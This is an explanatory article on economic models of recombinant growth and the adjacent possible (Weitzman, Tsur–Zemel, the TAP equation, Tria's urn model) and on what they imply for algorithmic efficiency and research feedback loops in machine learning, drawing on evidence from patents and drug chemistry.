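# Recombinant growth and the adjacent possible in machine learning research

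## Ideas, research effort and progress in AI algorithms

Recombinant growth is an economic account of discovery in which people make new ideas by combining existing ones, and each new idea then becomes material for further combinations. The related idea of the adjacent possible refers to everything one step away from what exists now, a set that changes with each step. On both views, progress can give a field more things to try. Many economists stress instead that researchers make the easier discoveries first, so later ones take more effort, a tendency they call fishing out. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, is useful for comparing these accounts because it has a fairly natural measure of progress in how much calculation it takes to get a given result.

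### Training, loss and compute

A machine learning model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model, for instance, takes in text and returns a probability for each word that might come next. A training run sets the parameters. The computer runs the model on a batch of text, compares the probabilities with the words that actually followed, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps on one batch after another, many thousands of times.

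The loss is the error score that training reduces. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right word, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it a probability of 0.05 would have a loss of about 3.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic a computer does, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a model uses compute once, and running the finished model (inference) uses more with every question. "Algorithm" here means the whole method of training: the architecture (the form of the function), the rule for adjusting the parameters and, in common but loose usage, the choice and preparation of the data.

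A better algorithm gets the same result from less compute. Suppose the standard method needs 8 × 10^20 operations to reach a loss of 3.0, and a new method needs 2 × 10^20. If algorithmic efficiency, written A, is 1 for the old method, it is 4 for the new one. A company that keeps using 8 × 10^20 operations will now reach a lower loss, which would have required 3.2 × 10^21 operations under the old method. Researchers call that larger number the company's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by A. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress both as the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute.

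OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, the training needed to match its loss had fallen 700-fold, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That is about 2.5-fold a year.

### How fast efficiency is improving

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, falls about 13-fold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The main example in Roodman and Bye's summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), is a test of PhD-level science. In under 18 months, the cost of scoring 75% on it fell from about 30 cents a question, in January 2025, to four hundredths of a cent.

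This 13-fold figure combines changes in algorithms, hardware and pricing. Better methods let a smaller model reach the same performance, chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and sellers change their margins. Margins probably matter a good deal just after a new level of performance appears. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls 66% a quarter at first but only 32% a quarter two years later, and they suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors arrive.

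Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the effect of better algorithms on AI prices from the effects of cheaper hardware and changing profit margins. Using prices from 2024 and 2025, they found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, reasoning that competition keeps their prices close to cost. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attributed the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to algorithms.

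Estimates of how fast prices are falling depend heavily on what is measured. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) followed the posted prices of individual models over 2025 and 2026 and found a fall of only about 10% a year. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, the fall was roughly 50% a year. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use much more text. Part of the gap with Epoch AI's figure is surely that Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers thousands of models at their posted prices.

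All of these are costs of running models, whereas A, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, concerns training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study estimating that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly two- to sixfold a year. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Epoch AI's Anson Ho (2026) reviewed the available estimates and gave a best guess of about tenfold a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The interval is wide because companies seldom publish how much compute they used, benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, and there is very little public data on the later stages of training, where reasoning models get much of their ability. Older estimates may also be out of date, since Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures reasoning models have improved two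 to three times as fast as other models.

It is also unclear what the estimates measure. Ho thinks that much of the measured gain comes from better data. Developers filter text more carefully, generate synthetic text, and train small models on the output of large ones. When a small model is trained this way, the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the large model, which makes the small one look more efficient than it is.

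A also depends on the size of the model being trained. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives more than 20,000-fold, though this extrapolates across some five orders of magnitude. Measured efficiency can therefore rise when a company applies an old idea at greater scale, even if nobody discovers anything new that year.

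### The equation for idea production

Research has inputs too, namely researchers, human or artificial, and experiment compute. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas, as opposed to final training runs or serving users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the run that produces a named model as the end of a long exploration, in which a company tries ideas at various scales and trains models it will never release. R denotes all research input together.

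Economists have a standard equation linking R to A. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to study the productivity of whole economies, and others have since applied it to computer chips, farming and medicine. In the version that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use, with the letters adapted, it reads:

growth of A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

Growth here means the yearly change in efficiency, A, divided by A. It equals a constant c, times research input raised to the power λ (lambda), times the current value of A raised to the power minus β (beta).

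λ is the gain from parallel effort. If research input doubles overnight, growth rises by a factor of 2^λ. That is a full doubling when λ is 1, but only a factor of about 1.4 when λ is 0.5, as one would expect if teams duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

β describes what happens as A climbs. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that the same research input buys. If β is 0, the level already reached makes no difference, and a constant research effort produces constant percentage growth for as long as the equation holds. A negative β would mean that a team of fixed size keeps speeding up.

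Jones's own form describes the absolute change in A. Multiplying both sides by A gives

change in A per year = c·R^λ·A^φ, where φ = 1 − β.

The two forms are equivalent, so the same data can support both the claim that past ideas help future ones and the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. If φ is 0.4, for example, earlier progress makes the next improvement larger in absolute terms. But β is then 0.6, so percentage growth will slow unless research input keeps rising.

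β is also a net figure, so measuring it does not reveal the size of the opposing effects that produce it. Suppose a team finds a rule for adjusting parameters that halves the cost of every training run. The discovery lowers β because later experiments become cheaper and people can combine the rule with new architectures. It also raises β because the team has used up one of the easier finds, and whoever wants the next halving has to look somewhere less obvious.

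The ratio r = λ/β sums up the returns to research. It is the number of doublings of efficiency gained for each doubling of cumulative research input. To see where the ratio comes from, suppose that A grows at a steady percentage rate while R grows steadily as well. For the right-hand side of the equation to stay constant, the rise in R^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β), so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Hence

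r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R.

When R grows exponentially, cumulative input grows at the same rate in the long run, so the definition by doublings agrees with this ratio. If research input triples every year, r is 1 when efficiency also triples and about 2.1 when efficiency rises tenfold. The estimate of r therefore depends on whether A improves threefold or tenfold a year, which is disputed.

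Research input is also hard to measure. In computer chess, for example, Erdil and colleagues note that one could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrow count usually grows faster in a young field because it starts from almost nothing, and faster input growth lowers the estimate of r. Leaving out the compute used for experiments also distorts the estimate. Erdil and colleagues report that in practice it is often impossible to find a measure of research input that fits the data significantly better than assuming research effort has no effect (λ = 0).

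### Whether discoveries leave more to find

In Martin Weitzman's 1998 model, new ideas are combinations of old ones, and the combinations multiply so quickly that growth depends on how many of them people can process. Samuel Kortum, writing a year earlier, treated ideas as random draws from a fixed distribution, with only the best draw so far in use. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares the two models and shows that after K draws, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1 in K. Multiplying combinations would tend to push down β, the degree to which ideas get harder to find, and increasingly rare records would push it up. Both could happen in the same field, including AI research, if untried combinations multiplied while a smaller share of them were good.

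While people do the research, the answer mostly determines how fast companies must add staff and chips to keep up the pace. It determines more once AI systems do much of the work, because A then feeds back into R. With hardware held fixed, a more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or abler ones, and these look for better algorithms still. This is the software feedback loop. In the simplest version research input rises in proportion to A, so A can take the place of R in the equation:

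growth of A = c·A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is even slightly larger than β (r above 1), and slows down if λ is even slightly smaller (r below 1). With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency makes growth about 7% faster. If β is 0.7 instead, r is about 0.86 and each doubling makes growth about 7% slower.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that automating research does not guarantee acceleration, and they give a more general condition that multiplies r by two further quantities: the percentage rise in effective research input from a 1% rise in AI capability, and the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in A. Progress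 accelerates by itself if the product of all three exceeds 1. The simple version above assumes that the two added quantities multiply to 1. Their product may well be less than 1 if AI researchers need more compute to test their ideas, since the feedback loop by itself adds no chips.

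## The case that new ideas multiply what can be tried

Breeders at an agricultural research station cross existing plant varieties, test the offspring and use the few that turn out well as parents in later crosses. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) takes this procedure as a model of how people produce ideas. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* retells one of Weitzman's examples, Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament. Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of the lamp before one worked. Other inventors could then use the finished bulb as a part in desk lamps, spotlights and headlights.

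In Weitzman's model, discovery speeds up only until there are more combinations than people can test.

### From pairs of ideas to a law of growth

The model starts with a stock of useful ideas. Weitzman calls their number A, a letter that stands here for a count of ideas and has nothing to do with algorithmic efficiency. Each idea can pair up with A − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

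A(A − 1)/2.

With 10 ideas there are 45 pairs, and with 20 there are 190. Doubling the stock roughly quadruples the pairs.

Most of these pairs are old, and researchers have already had a chance to try them, so the pairs that matter in a given year are those with at least one idea that did not exist the year before. Weitzman calls these new pairs seed ideas. Their number, H, is this year's count of pairs minus last year's.

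A seed idea is worth nothing until somebody develops it, and that costs money. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate Weitzman's assumptions about this step. The probability of success, π, depends on how much researchers spend on each seed idea. It is zero if they spend nothing, it rises with spending, and each further dollar adds no more to it than the one before. If researchers spread a budget R evenly over H seed ideas, each gets R/H, and

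new ideas = H × π(R/H).

Early on, H is small and a society can afford to give every seed idea a proper trial, so more seed ideas mean more successes. But H grows faster than the budget, and the sum behind each seed idea shrinks. For very small sums the curve of π is practically a straight line with slope π′(0), which is the chance of success that the first dollar buys. The formula becomes

new ideas ≈ H × π′(0) × R/H = π′(0) × R

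and H has dropped out. Twice as many seed ideas on the same budget means half the money for each, hence half the chance for each, and as many successes as before. One new idea then costs 1/π′(0), however many combinations are waiting.

Tsur and Zemel also derive what an idea costs before the price settles. Let C′(A) be the number of extra pairs that one more idea creates, which is about A. In continuous time, H equals C′(A) times the rate at which new ideas arrive. Putting this into the formula for new ideas and cancelling the rate on both sides leaves π(R/H) = 1/C′(A). The spending per seed idea is therefore π⁻¹(1/C′(A)), where π⁻¹ converts a probability of success back into the spending that buys it. There are C′(A) seed ideas for every new idea, so

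new ideas per year = R ÷ unit cost, where unit cost = C′(A) × π⁻¹(1/C′(A)).

Suppose spending x million dollars on a seed idea gives it a probability π(x) = x/(x + 100) of working. A new idea then costs about $112 million when there are 10 existing ideas, $101 million when there are 100, and $100.1 million when there are 1,000. The cost approaches a floor of 1/π′(0), or $100 million.

So having more combinations makes ideas cheaper at first, but eventually brings almost no further gain. Combining ideas in threes instead of pairs would change little. A hundred ideas make 161,700 triples, compared with 4,950 pairs, but with the same π the price would only reach the same floor sooner. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones finds it disappointing that the combinatorics plays essentially no part in setting the growth rate.

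### A worked example

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through the early phase with 100 starting ideas and a success rate of 1 in 100. The 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, and testing them all yields about 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs. Researchers have already tested 4,950 of these, and testing the remaining 6,076 yields about 61 more ideas. The table continues the calculation and compares it with two other rules for how much testing researchers do, all at the same success rate. Its figures are numbers of ideas.

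| Round | Researchers test every fresh pair | 1,000 tests a round | 10 tests per existing idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 149 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 210 | 120 | 121 |
| 3 | 319 | 130 | 133 |
| 4 | 607 | 140 | 146 |
| 5 | 1,939 | 150 | 161 |
| 6 | 18,889 | 160 | 177 |
| 7 | about 1.8 million | 170 | 195 |

When researchers test every possible pair of ideas, the growth rate of ideas rises over time, because each new idea can be paired with every existing one. If about one pair in 100 yields a further idea, a new idea leads to about one more when there are 100 existing ideas, and about ten more when there are 1,000.

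If researchers run 1,000 tests a round, they find 10 new ideas each round, however many combinations are available. The number of ideas grows linearly, so its percentage growth rate falls. After 100 rounds there would be 1,100 ideas and about 604,000 possible pairs, of which researchers would have tested 100,000. The backlog of untested pairs keeps growing, but it doesn't speed up discovery.

With ten tests per existing idea, the stock grows by 10% a round for as long as the rule holds. Weitzman had this case in mind for the long run. Useful ideas raise a society's output, and a fixed share of output goes to research, so the research budget rises with the number of ideas. The share of pairs that anyone has tested still falls towards zero, and is under 2% after 50 rounds.

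The essay illustrates the switch between the two phases by supposing that each test costs $1 million. At that price, the entire 2020 output of the United States, about $21 trillion, would have paid for 21 million tests. Testing every new pair takes fewer than 2 million tests in the sixth round, less than a tenth of that number, but more than 150 million in the seventh. A society could therefore go from being short of ideas to being short of money in one round. Weitzman remarked in passing that a long slow stretch followed by an explosion resembles the history of innovation. The steady growth of income per person over the past century would fit the later phase, but this is weak evidence because many other growth models also predict steady growth.

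Under the long-run law, researchers find π′(0) × R new ideas a year, so the stock of ideas, A, grows at the proportional rate π′(0)·R·A^(−1). This is the general equation for idea production with λ, β and r all equal to 1. Percentage growth therefore falls unless research input grows as fast as the stock, even though researchers are not running out of things to try.

This counts ideas, but their number is a poor guide to progress unless one knows how much each contributes. If every new idea in machine learning cut the compute needed for a given result by the same percentage, a constant research budget would produce constant percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency, and β for efficiency would be 0. If later ideas brought smaller percentage savings, β would be higher. Weitzman's model does not settle which of these is true, but it does imply that a limit on processing ideas can set a field's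 pace even when combinations are abundant. In AI research, that limit could be experiment compute.

### Choosing how much to spend

Weitzman took the share of output that goes to research as given, while Tsur and Zemel let society choose it. In their model, people can consume each year's output, add it to capital such as machines and buildings, or spend it on research. A regulator sets a tax to pay for research and tries to make people as well off as possible over time, giving less weight to the distant future.

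Research and capital compete for the same money, so the best policy is to invest in whichever adds more to output. A growing economy with many ideas and little capital does no research for a while and builds up its capital. One with plenty of capital puts its whole output into research, even running down capital to pay for consumption. Once an extra dollar brings the same return in either use, ideas and capital grow together along a path that Tsur and Zemel call a turnpike. The share of output going to research settles at a constant level on this path, so Weitzman's fixed share is a sensible choice in the long run, though it can be far from the best choice early on.

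Growth may also fail to continue at all. It can continue only if the long-run return on capital exceeds the rate at which people discount the future. That return is higher when ideas are cheap to produce (a high π′(0)) and when there are more workers to use each idea. The growth rate in the long run is

(return on capital − discount rate) ÷ σ

where σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If capital returns 6% a year, people discount the future at 2% and σ is 2, the economy grows by 2% a year. An economy that meets this condition can still stagnate if it begins with too little capital, because research then never pays. It may have a huge number of untried combinations and no good reason to test any of them.

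### Most combinations are "chicken ice cream"

Even a few objects can be combined in a very large number of ways. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives the example of ordering twenty objects, such as the steps in making a computer chip. There are more than 10^18 possible orders, and someone who had tried one every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them. The economist Paul Romer used to present such calculations in seminars, and another economist, George Akerlof, reportedly responded to one by asking how many of the combinations were like chicken ice cream.

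Weitzman's model allows for useless combinations, since π can be as low as one likes, but its results depend heavily on how low π is. If only 1 pair in 10,000 works, testing all 4,950 pairs of the original 100 ideas yields half an idea on average, and the process will most likely stop there. Each new idea creates about A fresh pairs, so growth explodes only if A times the success rate exceeds 1. In the later phase, where money limits testing, the growth rate is proportional to the success rate. With ten tests per existing idea, growth would be 0.1% a round if 1 pair in 10,000 worked, compared with 10% if 1 in 100 did.

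The objection is stronger if the success rate falls as ideas accumulate. Suppose it is 1 in 100 when there are 100 ideas, 1 in 200 when there are 200, and so on. Ten tests per existing idea will then produce ten new ideas a round however many ideas there are, so growth becomes linear instead of exponential. Even testing every fresh pair no longer produces explosive growth, because the falling success rate cancels the extra pairs.

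*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that steady growth in the model depends on a constant proportion of combinations being viable, which nothing guarantees. Combining ideas might get harder once they are themselves large assemblies of earlier ideas. It might also get easier if people invent tools, such as artificial intelligence, that help them find the good combinations. In the cases Weitzman explored, growth can stop if combining gets harder and ideas matter enough for progress, and it can become infinite if combining gets easier.

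A partial answer to Akerlof is that nobody tests combinations at random. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom the essay quotes, wrote that sterile combinations never come to an inventor's mind. A cook can dismiss chicken ice cream without making any, so the idea uses almost none of the research budget. The success rate that matters is the one among combinations people test, and good judgement can keep it well above the rate among all combinations. But judgement does not guarantee that the number of promising combinations grows as fast as the total, and counting pairs cannot show whether it does.

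### Evidence from patents and medicines

The US Patent Office labels every patent with codes for the technologies that make the invention new. One code covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring and testing. When examiners add a code, they also relabel older patents, which lets researchers compare inventions from different centuries. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues used the codes to study US patents from 1790 to 2010 in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014).

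They found that 77% of the patents carried two or more codes. Patents with a single code made up nearly half of the total in the nineteenth century but only about 12% by the end of the period. Around 60% of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and this share hardly changed in almost 200 years. But new codes became rare after about 1870. There were some 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century, and there are about 161,000 now.

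Inventors have used only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Youn and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that many of the resulting inventions would be useless, like an espresso-making toothbrush. They also found that inventors do not search at random. With 10,000 codes, they estimate, a random search would repeat a combination about once in 10,000 tries, whereas 40% of patents reuse one. This supports the reply to Akerlof that people mostly try combinations they have some reason to believe in.

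These figures partly support Weitzman's model. Recombination seems to be the normal way to invent, and there are far more combinations than anyone has tried. But in the model, successful combinations become new ingredients, whereas the list of codes has barely grown for more than a century. The number of possible combinations kept rising mainly because inventors put more codes into each patent. The codes may be too broad to show new ingredients, since an examiner can file a real advance under an old heading.

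Jones regards a 2013 study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas as the best evidence on the subject. It found that half of US patents in the 1800s combined existing technologies in a new way, and that over three quarters have done so in recent decades. More than 80% of all the technologies ever developed are still used in new patents, so old ideas apparently remain available to combine for a very long time. The rising share is hard to reconcile with the constant 60% that Youn and colleagues report, presumably because the two studies define a novel combination differently.

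*Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (Clancy, 2018) is less encouraging. It found that US patents have made fewer and fewer novel connections between technologies since the 1950s. In Clancy's account, researchers learn which components go well together from combinations that have already succeeded, and they can use up the available ideas unless someone discovers new connections.

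Clancy's finding and the constant 60% could both be right. A patent that joins technologies X, Y and Z is a new combination if no earlier patent had all three, even if every pair among them is familiar. As patents are assigned more codes, more of them will be new in this weak sense, so the rate of new combinations can be high even when new connections are scarce.

Patent codes are an administrative system, and it would be better to observe the ingredients directly. Teng (2025) does this for anti-allergic drugs in *Innovation through Recombination*. A small drug molecule consists largely of a carbon framework and functional groups, which are clusters of atoms that determine how the molecule behaves in the body. The painkiller acetaminophen, for instance, has two functional groups. Teng used a standard algorithm to identify the groups in 13,786 drugs that 310 firms patented between 1990 and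 2010, and found 1,044 different ones. A drug counts as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug had, and as a recombination if all its groups are known but the firm had never combined them before.

On this measure 79% of the drugs were recombinations and 13% were novel, and most of the rest repeated a combination the firm had already used. If recombinations have to be new to the whole market, not just to the firm, their share drops to 65%. Novel drugs fell from 20% of the total in 1990 to 8% in 2010, while recombinations rose from 68% to 82%. Teng describes total output as stable at roughly 650 drugs a year, although the average for the last five years was 526.

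Teng asked whether recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas and slows progress. The stable output suggests that recombination has mostly made up for the decline in novelty, though perhaps with lower-quality drugs. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, the novel ones raised the firm's share price more when they were patented, and later patents cited them more often.

Teng also fitted a model of competing firms to the data. Without recombination, growth in the model is 80% lower in the short run and eventually stops. It stops largely because the model assumes that firms looking for new ingredients will increasingly find ones that other firms already have. That assumption is reasonable given the fall in novelty, but it almost guarantees that growth without recombination will stop.

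The comparison between firms is perhaps more useful for judging Weitzman's account. Firms whose earlier drugs contained 1% more functional groups patented about 1.07% more drugs in the next five-year period, or 0.88% more after Teng adjusted for firm size. If the number of possible pairs determined how many drugs a firm developed, firms with twice as many functional groups should have patented about four times as many drugs. They patented roughly twice as many, which is what one would expect if firms could test only some of their combinations and had research budgets in proportion to the number of functional groups they had used. This is a correlation, and more capable firms may simply have more functional groups and more patents.

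## The adjacent possible and models of expanding options

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman reached a similar account of growth through chemistry. His adjacent possible is the set of molecules that do not yet exist in a mixture but are "one reaction step away from the actual" (quoted in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, 2025). Once one of these molecules forms, it can react in turn, which brings some molecules that were two steps away within one step.

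Kauffman extends the idea to living things in *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009). Before there were multicelled organisms, no single step could have led to a swim bladder, the gas-filled sac that keeps a fish from sinking, but a single step could once there were lungfish.

So far this resembles Weitzman's growing stock of pairs. But anyone with a list of ideas can list all the pairs, while Kauffman holds that nobody can list everything that evolution or technology could do next. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) he contrasts evolution with billiards, where a physicist can state all the possible positions and momenta of the balls in advance. The bones of the middle ear evolved from the jaw bones of an early fish, and he doubts that anyone could list all such future uses even for the parts of the human body. He argues that without a list of the possibilities, nobody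 can assign probabilities to them either.

Kauffman's claim is stronger than saying that the future is hard to predict. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) points out that a chaotic system can be unpredictable even though all its possible states are known. It adds that a single space of states is enough in principle at the microscopic level, so Kauffman's claim has to be about larger things, such as organs, tools and their uses.

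Some inventions can be anticipated. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) found that shifts in how people write about technologies can signal that two patent codes are about to appear together for the first time. This is easier than Kauffman's hard case, predicting a use that nobody has thought of, because the codes already exist and anyone could have listed the possible pairs.

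### The TAP equation

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, turn the theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) into arithmetic. If M is the number of objects that exist now, such as tools, species or songs, the number at the next step is

M(1 − μ) + Σ α_i·C(M, i), summed over i from 2 to M.

Here μ is the share of objects lost at each step to extinction or obsolescence, C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of M, and α_i is the fraction of those choices that yield something new. α_i usually falls as i rises, because larger combinations are harder to make work. For example, four objects give six pairs, four triples and one set of four. If α_i is 0.1 for pairs, 0.01 for triples and 0.001 for the set of four, the next step adds 0.6 + 0.04 + 0.001, or about 0.64 objects.

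The sum grows extremely fast. In *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) Kauffman sets α_i equal to α^i, and he starts the sum at i = 1, so that a single object can also give rise to a new one. Now take M brackets and multiply them out:

(1 + α)(1 + α)…(1 + α) = (1 + α)^M.

Each term in the expansion comes from picking either the 1 or the α from each bracket. Picking α from exactly i brackets gives α^i, and there are C(M, i) ways to do it. The expansion is therefore Kauffman's sum plus the single term made entirely of 1s, so his sum equals (1 + α)^M − 1.

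With α at 0.1, 10 objects yield about 1.6 new ones in a step, 50 yield 116, and 100 yield about 13,780. Pairs account for about 50 of those 13,780, and nearly all the rest come from combinations of many objects, typically around nine.

TAP also lets the same combination succeed again at every step, whereas Weitzman's researchers try each pair only once. Cortês and colleagues checked how much this matters when every combination works. Starting from two objects, the original equation gives 3, 7, 127 and then about 10^38. Without repeats, it gives 3, 6, 59 and then 6 × 10^17, so growth is slower but still explosive.

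The equation does not fit easily with Kauffman's own claim that nobody can list all the combinations in advance. Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, accept that claim but argue that the same must then be true of the things people combine. What counts as a usable part depends on what someone is trying to do, so there may be no definite M to put into the equation.

### A long plateau, then an explosion

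Cortês and colleagues found that M typically stays almost flat for a long time and then explodes. The table shows how many steps pass before the explosion if nothing goes extinct and if each extra object in a combination cuts the chance of success by a factor a.

| Factor a | Starting with 2 objects | Starting with 10 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 steps | 5 steps |
| 100 | 144 steps | 25 steps |
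| 1,000 | 1,392 steps | 216 steps |

Making combination harder delays the explosion roughly in proportion but doesn't prevent it. This is easiest to see when combinations of every size are equally likely to succeed. Each new object at least doubles the number of possible combinations, because it can be added to or left out of each existing one, so the wait for the next object falls by at least half. If the first new object takes 1,000 steps, the second takes at most 500 and the third at most 250, so the whole series would take at most 2,000 steps.

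Adding extinction to the model does not produce a stable balance. Starting from two objects, with α at 0.01 for combinations of every size, the critical extinction rate μ is 0.005. At higher rates all the objects die out, and at lower rates their number explodes, after 167 steps if μ is 0.004 and after 686 if μ is 0.004999.

In the two-scale variant, people mostly improve single objects and only rarely combine several. Cortês and colleagues let single objects yield new ones at a rate of 1% a step and gave each larger combination a chance of one in a million. The number of objects grew exponentially at 1% a step until there were about 17, around step 210, and then exploded. The earlier growth showed almost no sign that this was coming, so if a field worked this way, a long record of steady growth would be no evidence that steady growth would continue.

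But in TAP, all the combinations are tried at every step, whether there are 50 or 50 trillion. In Weitzman's model, the processing limit takes effect well before the number gets that large. Cortês and colleagues mention a version of TAP in which the number of inventors limits how many combinations can be generated and tested, but leave it for future work.

### An urn that gains new colours

*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) also models an expanding set of options, but allows only one trial at a time. An urn starts with N₀ balls, all of different colours. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, records its colour, and puts it back with ρ more balls of the same colour. The extra balls represent people's tendency to return to what they already know. If nobody has drawn that colour before, the person also adds ν + 1 balls in colours the urn has never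 contained, which represent the possibilities opened up by the novelty.

Suppose that n draws have produced D different colours. The urn then holds N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρn balls. Of these, N₀ + νD have colours that nobody has drawn, because each novelty adds ν + 1 of them and uses up one. The chance that the next draw is a novelty is therefore

dD/dn = (N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρn).

When ρ is larger than ν, copies of familiar colours eventually make up most of the urn, and the fraction of untried colours is close to νD/(ρn). A 1% rise in n then raises D by about ν/ρ percent, so D grows in proportion to n^(ν/ρ). If ν is 4 and ρ is 8, the exponent is one half, and it takes four times as many draws to double the number of novelties. The number of untried colours also doubles over those draws, but the chance that a given draw finds one falls by half.

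When ν equals ρ, D grows like n/log n. When ν is larger than ρ, which is the most favourable case, novelties settle at a constant share of draws, (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1). Expanding options therefore do not by themselves make discovery accelerate. TAP explodes because the number of trials grows along with the options.

The exponent plays much the same role as r, the returns to research, if draws stand for cumulative research input and we count novelties instead of measuring efficiency. It is the number of times D doubles for each doubling of n, and it can't exceed 1. Weitzman's long-run law also gives 1. Novelties per year can still rise if people make more draws each year.

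Tria and colleagues compared the model with records of books, online music listening, Wikipedia editing and the tags that people attach to web pages. In all four, the number of distinct items grew more slowly than the number of events, with exponents from 0.45 for words in books to 0.78 for tags. With an exponent of 0.45, a text twice as long has only about 37% more distinct words. Related items also clustered in time more than in shuffled versions of the records, as expected if one novelty leads to another.

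Slow growth in new words does not establish that options expand, because drawing words at random from a suitable fixed distribution also produces it. Tria, Loreto and Servedio (2018) acknowledge this in *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* and look instead at how much vocabulary size varies between texts of the same length. Random drawing would produce a spread proportional to the square root of the average vocabulary size, but in real texts the spread is proportional to the average itself. The urn model reproduces this when ρ is larger than ν. Other researchers attribute the same pattern to differences in topic between books.

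Comparing the model with two simpler urns shows the effect of triggering. An urn with a fixed set of colours eventually runs out of novelties. In an urn that gains colours at random moments, independently of earlier novelties, D grows only logarithmically. Triggering therefore makes D grow faster, but most of the evidence concerns things that were new to one person or one text, such as a song that a listener had not played before, and these are very different from inventions.

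### Fitting the theory to history

Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Technology*, apply a version of TAP to 2,000 years of world economic output. They describe the Industrial Revolution as a combinatorial explosion that was inevitable once the process began. Nobody knows how many technologies existed in the year 500, so they use the equation's output as the level of knowledge in a standard growth model. According to Prosocial World's *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025), by one of the modellers, the result matched the data almost perfectly after a colleague adjusted the parameters.

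In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, the economist Arthur Diamond (2026) regards this as curve-fitting. The modellers put the chance that a plausible combination succeeds at 0.0006, and Diamond asks what supports that number besides the good fit. They also rule out combinations of more than four goods, though even a pencil has at least five parts. The pencil is a weak counterexample, since someone can join the wood and graphite first and add the eraser later. But the cap greatly affects the growth rate. In the earlier example with 100 objects and α at 0.1, it would cut the yield of one step from 13,780 to about 613.

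Koppl and colleagues reply that fitting the data well with so few assumptions is a strength of the model. The good fit is less persuasive, though, because TAP produces a plateau and then an explosion for almost any parameters that avoid extinction, and the parameters determine when the explosion happens.

The patent evidence is somewhat better. Valverde, one of the modellers, counted how many later patents descend from each US patent through chains of citations, and found a distribution with a slope of 1.30. Simulations of TAP gave slopes between 1.10 and 1.35, depending on the parameters. The test was somewhat informative, because a measured slope of 2 would have counted against the model.

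The period after the take-off is harder to explain with TAP. Kauffman said in a 2023 talk that every new thing halves the wait for the next. Under the equation, this holds only if large combinations succeed as often as small ones. If the success rate falls steeply with size, the hundred-and-first object shortens the wait by about 2%. Diamond cites several economists who think innovation has slowed in recent decades. Koppl and colleagues reasonably answer that the model stops applying at the point where it predicts infinite growth, but this does not explain a slowdown long before that point.

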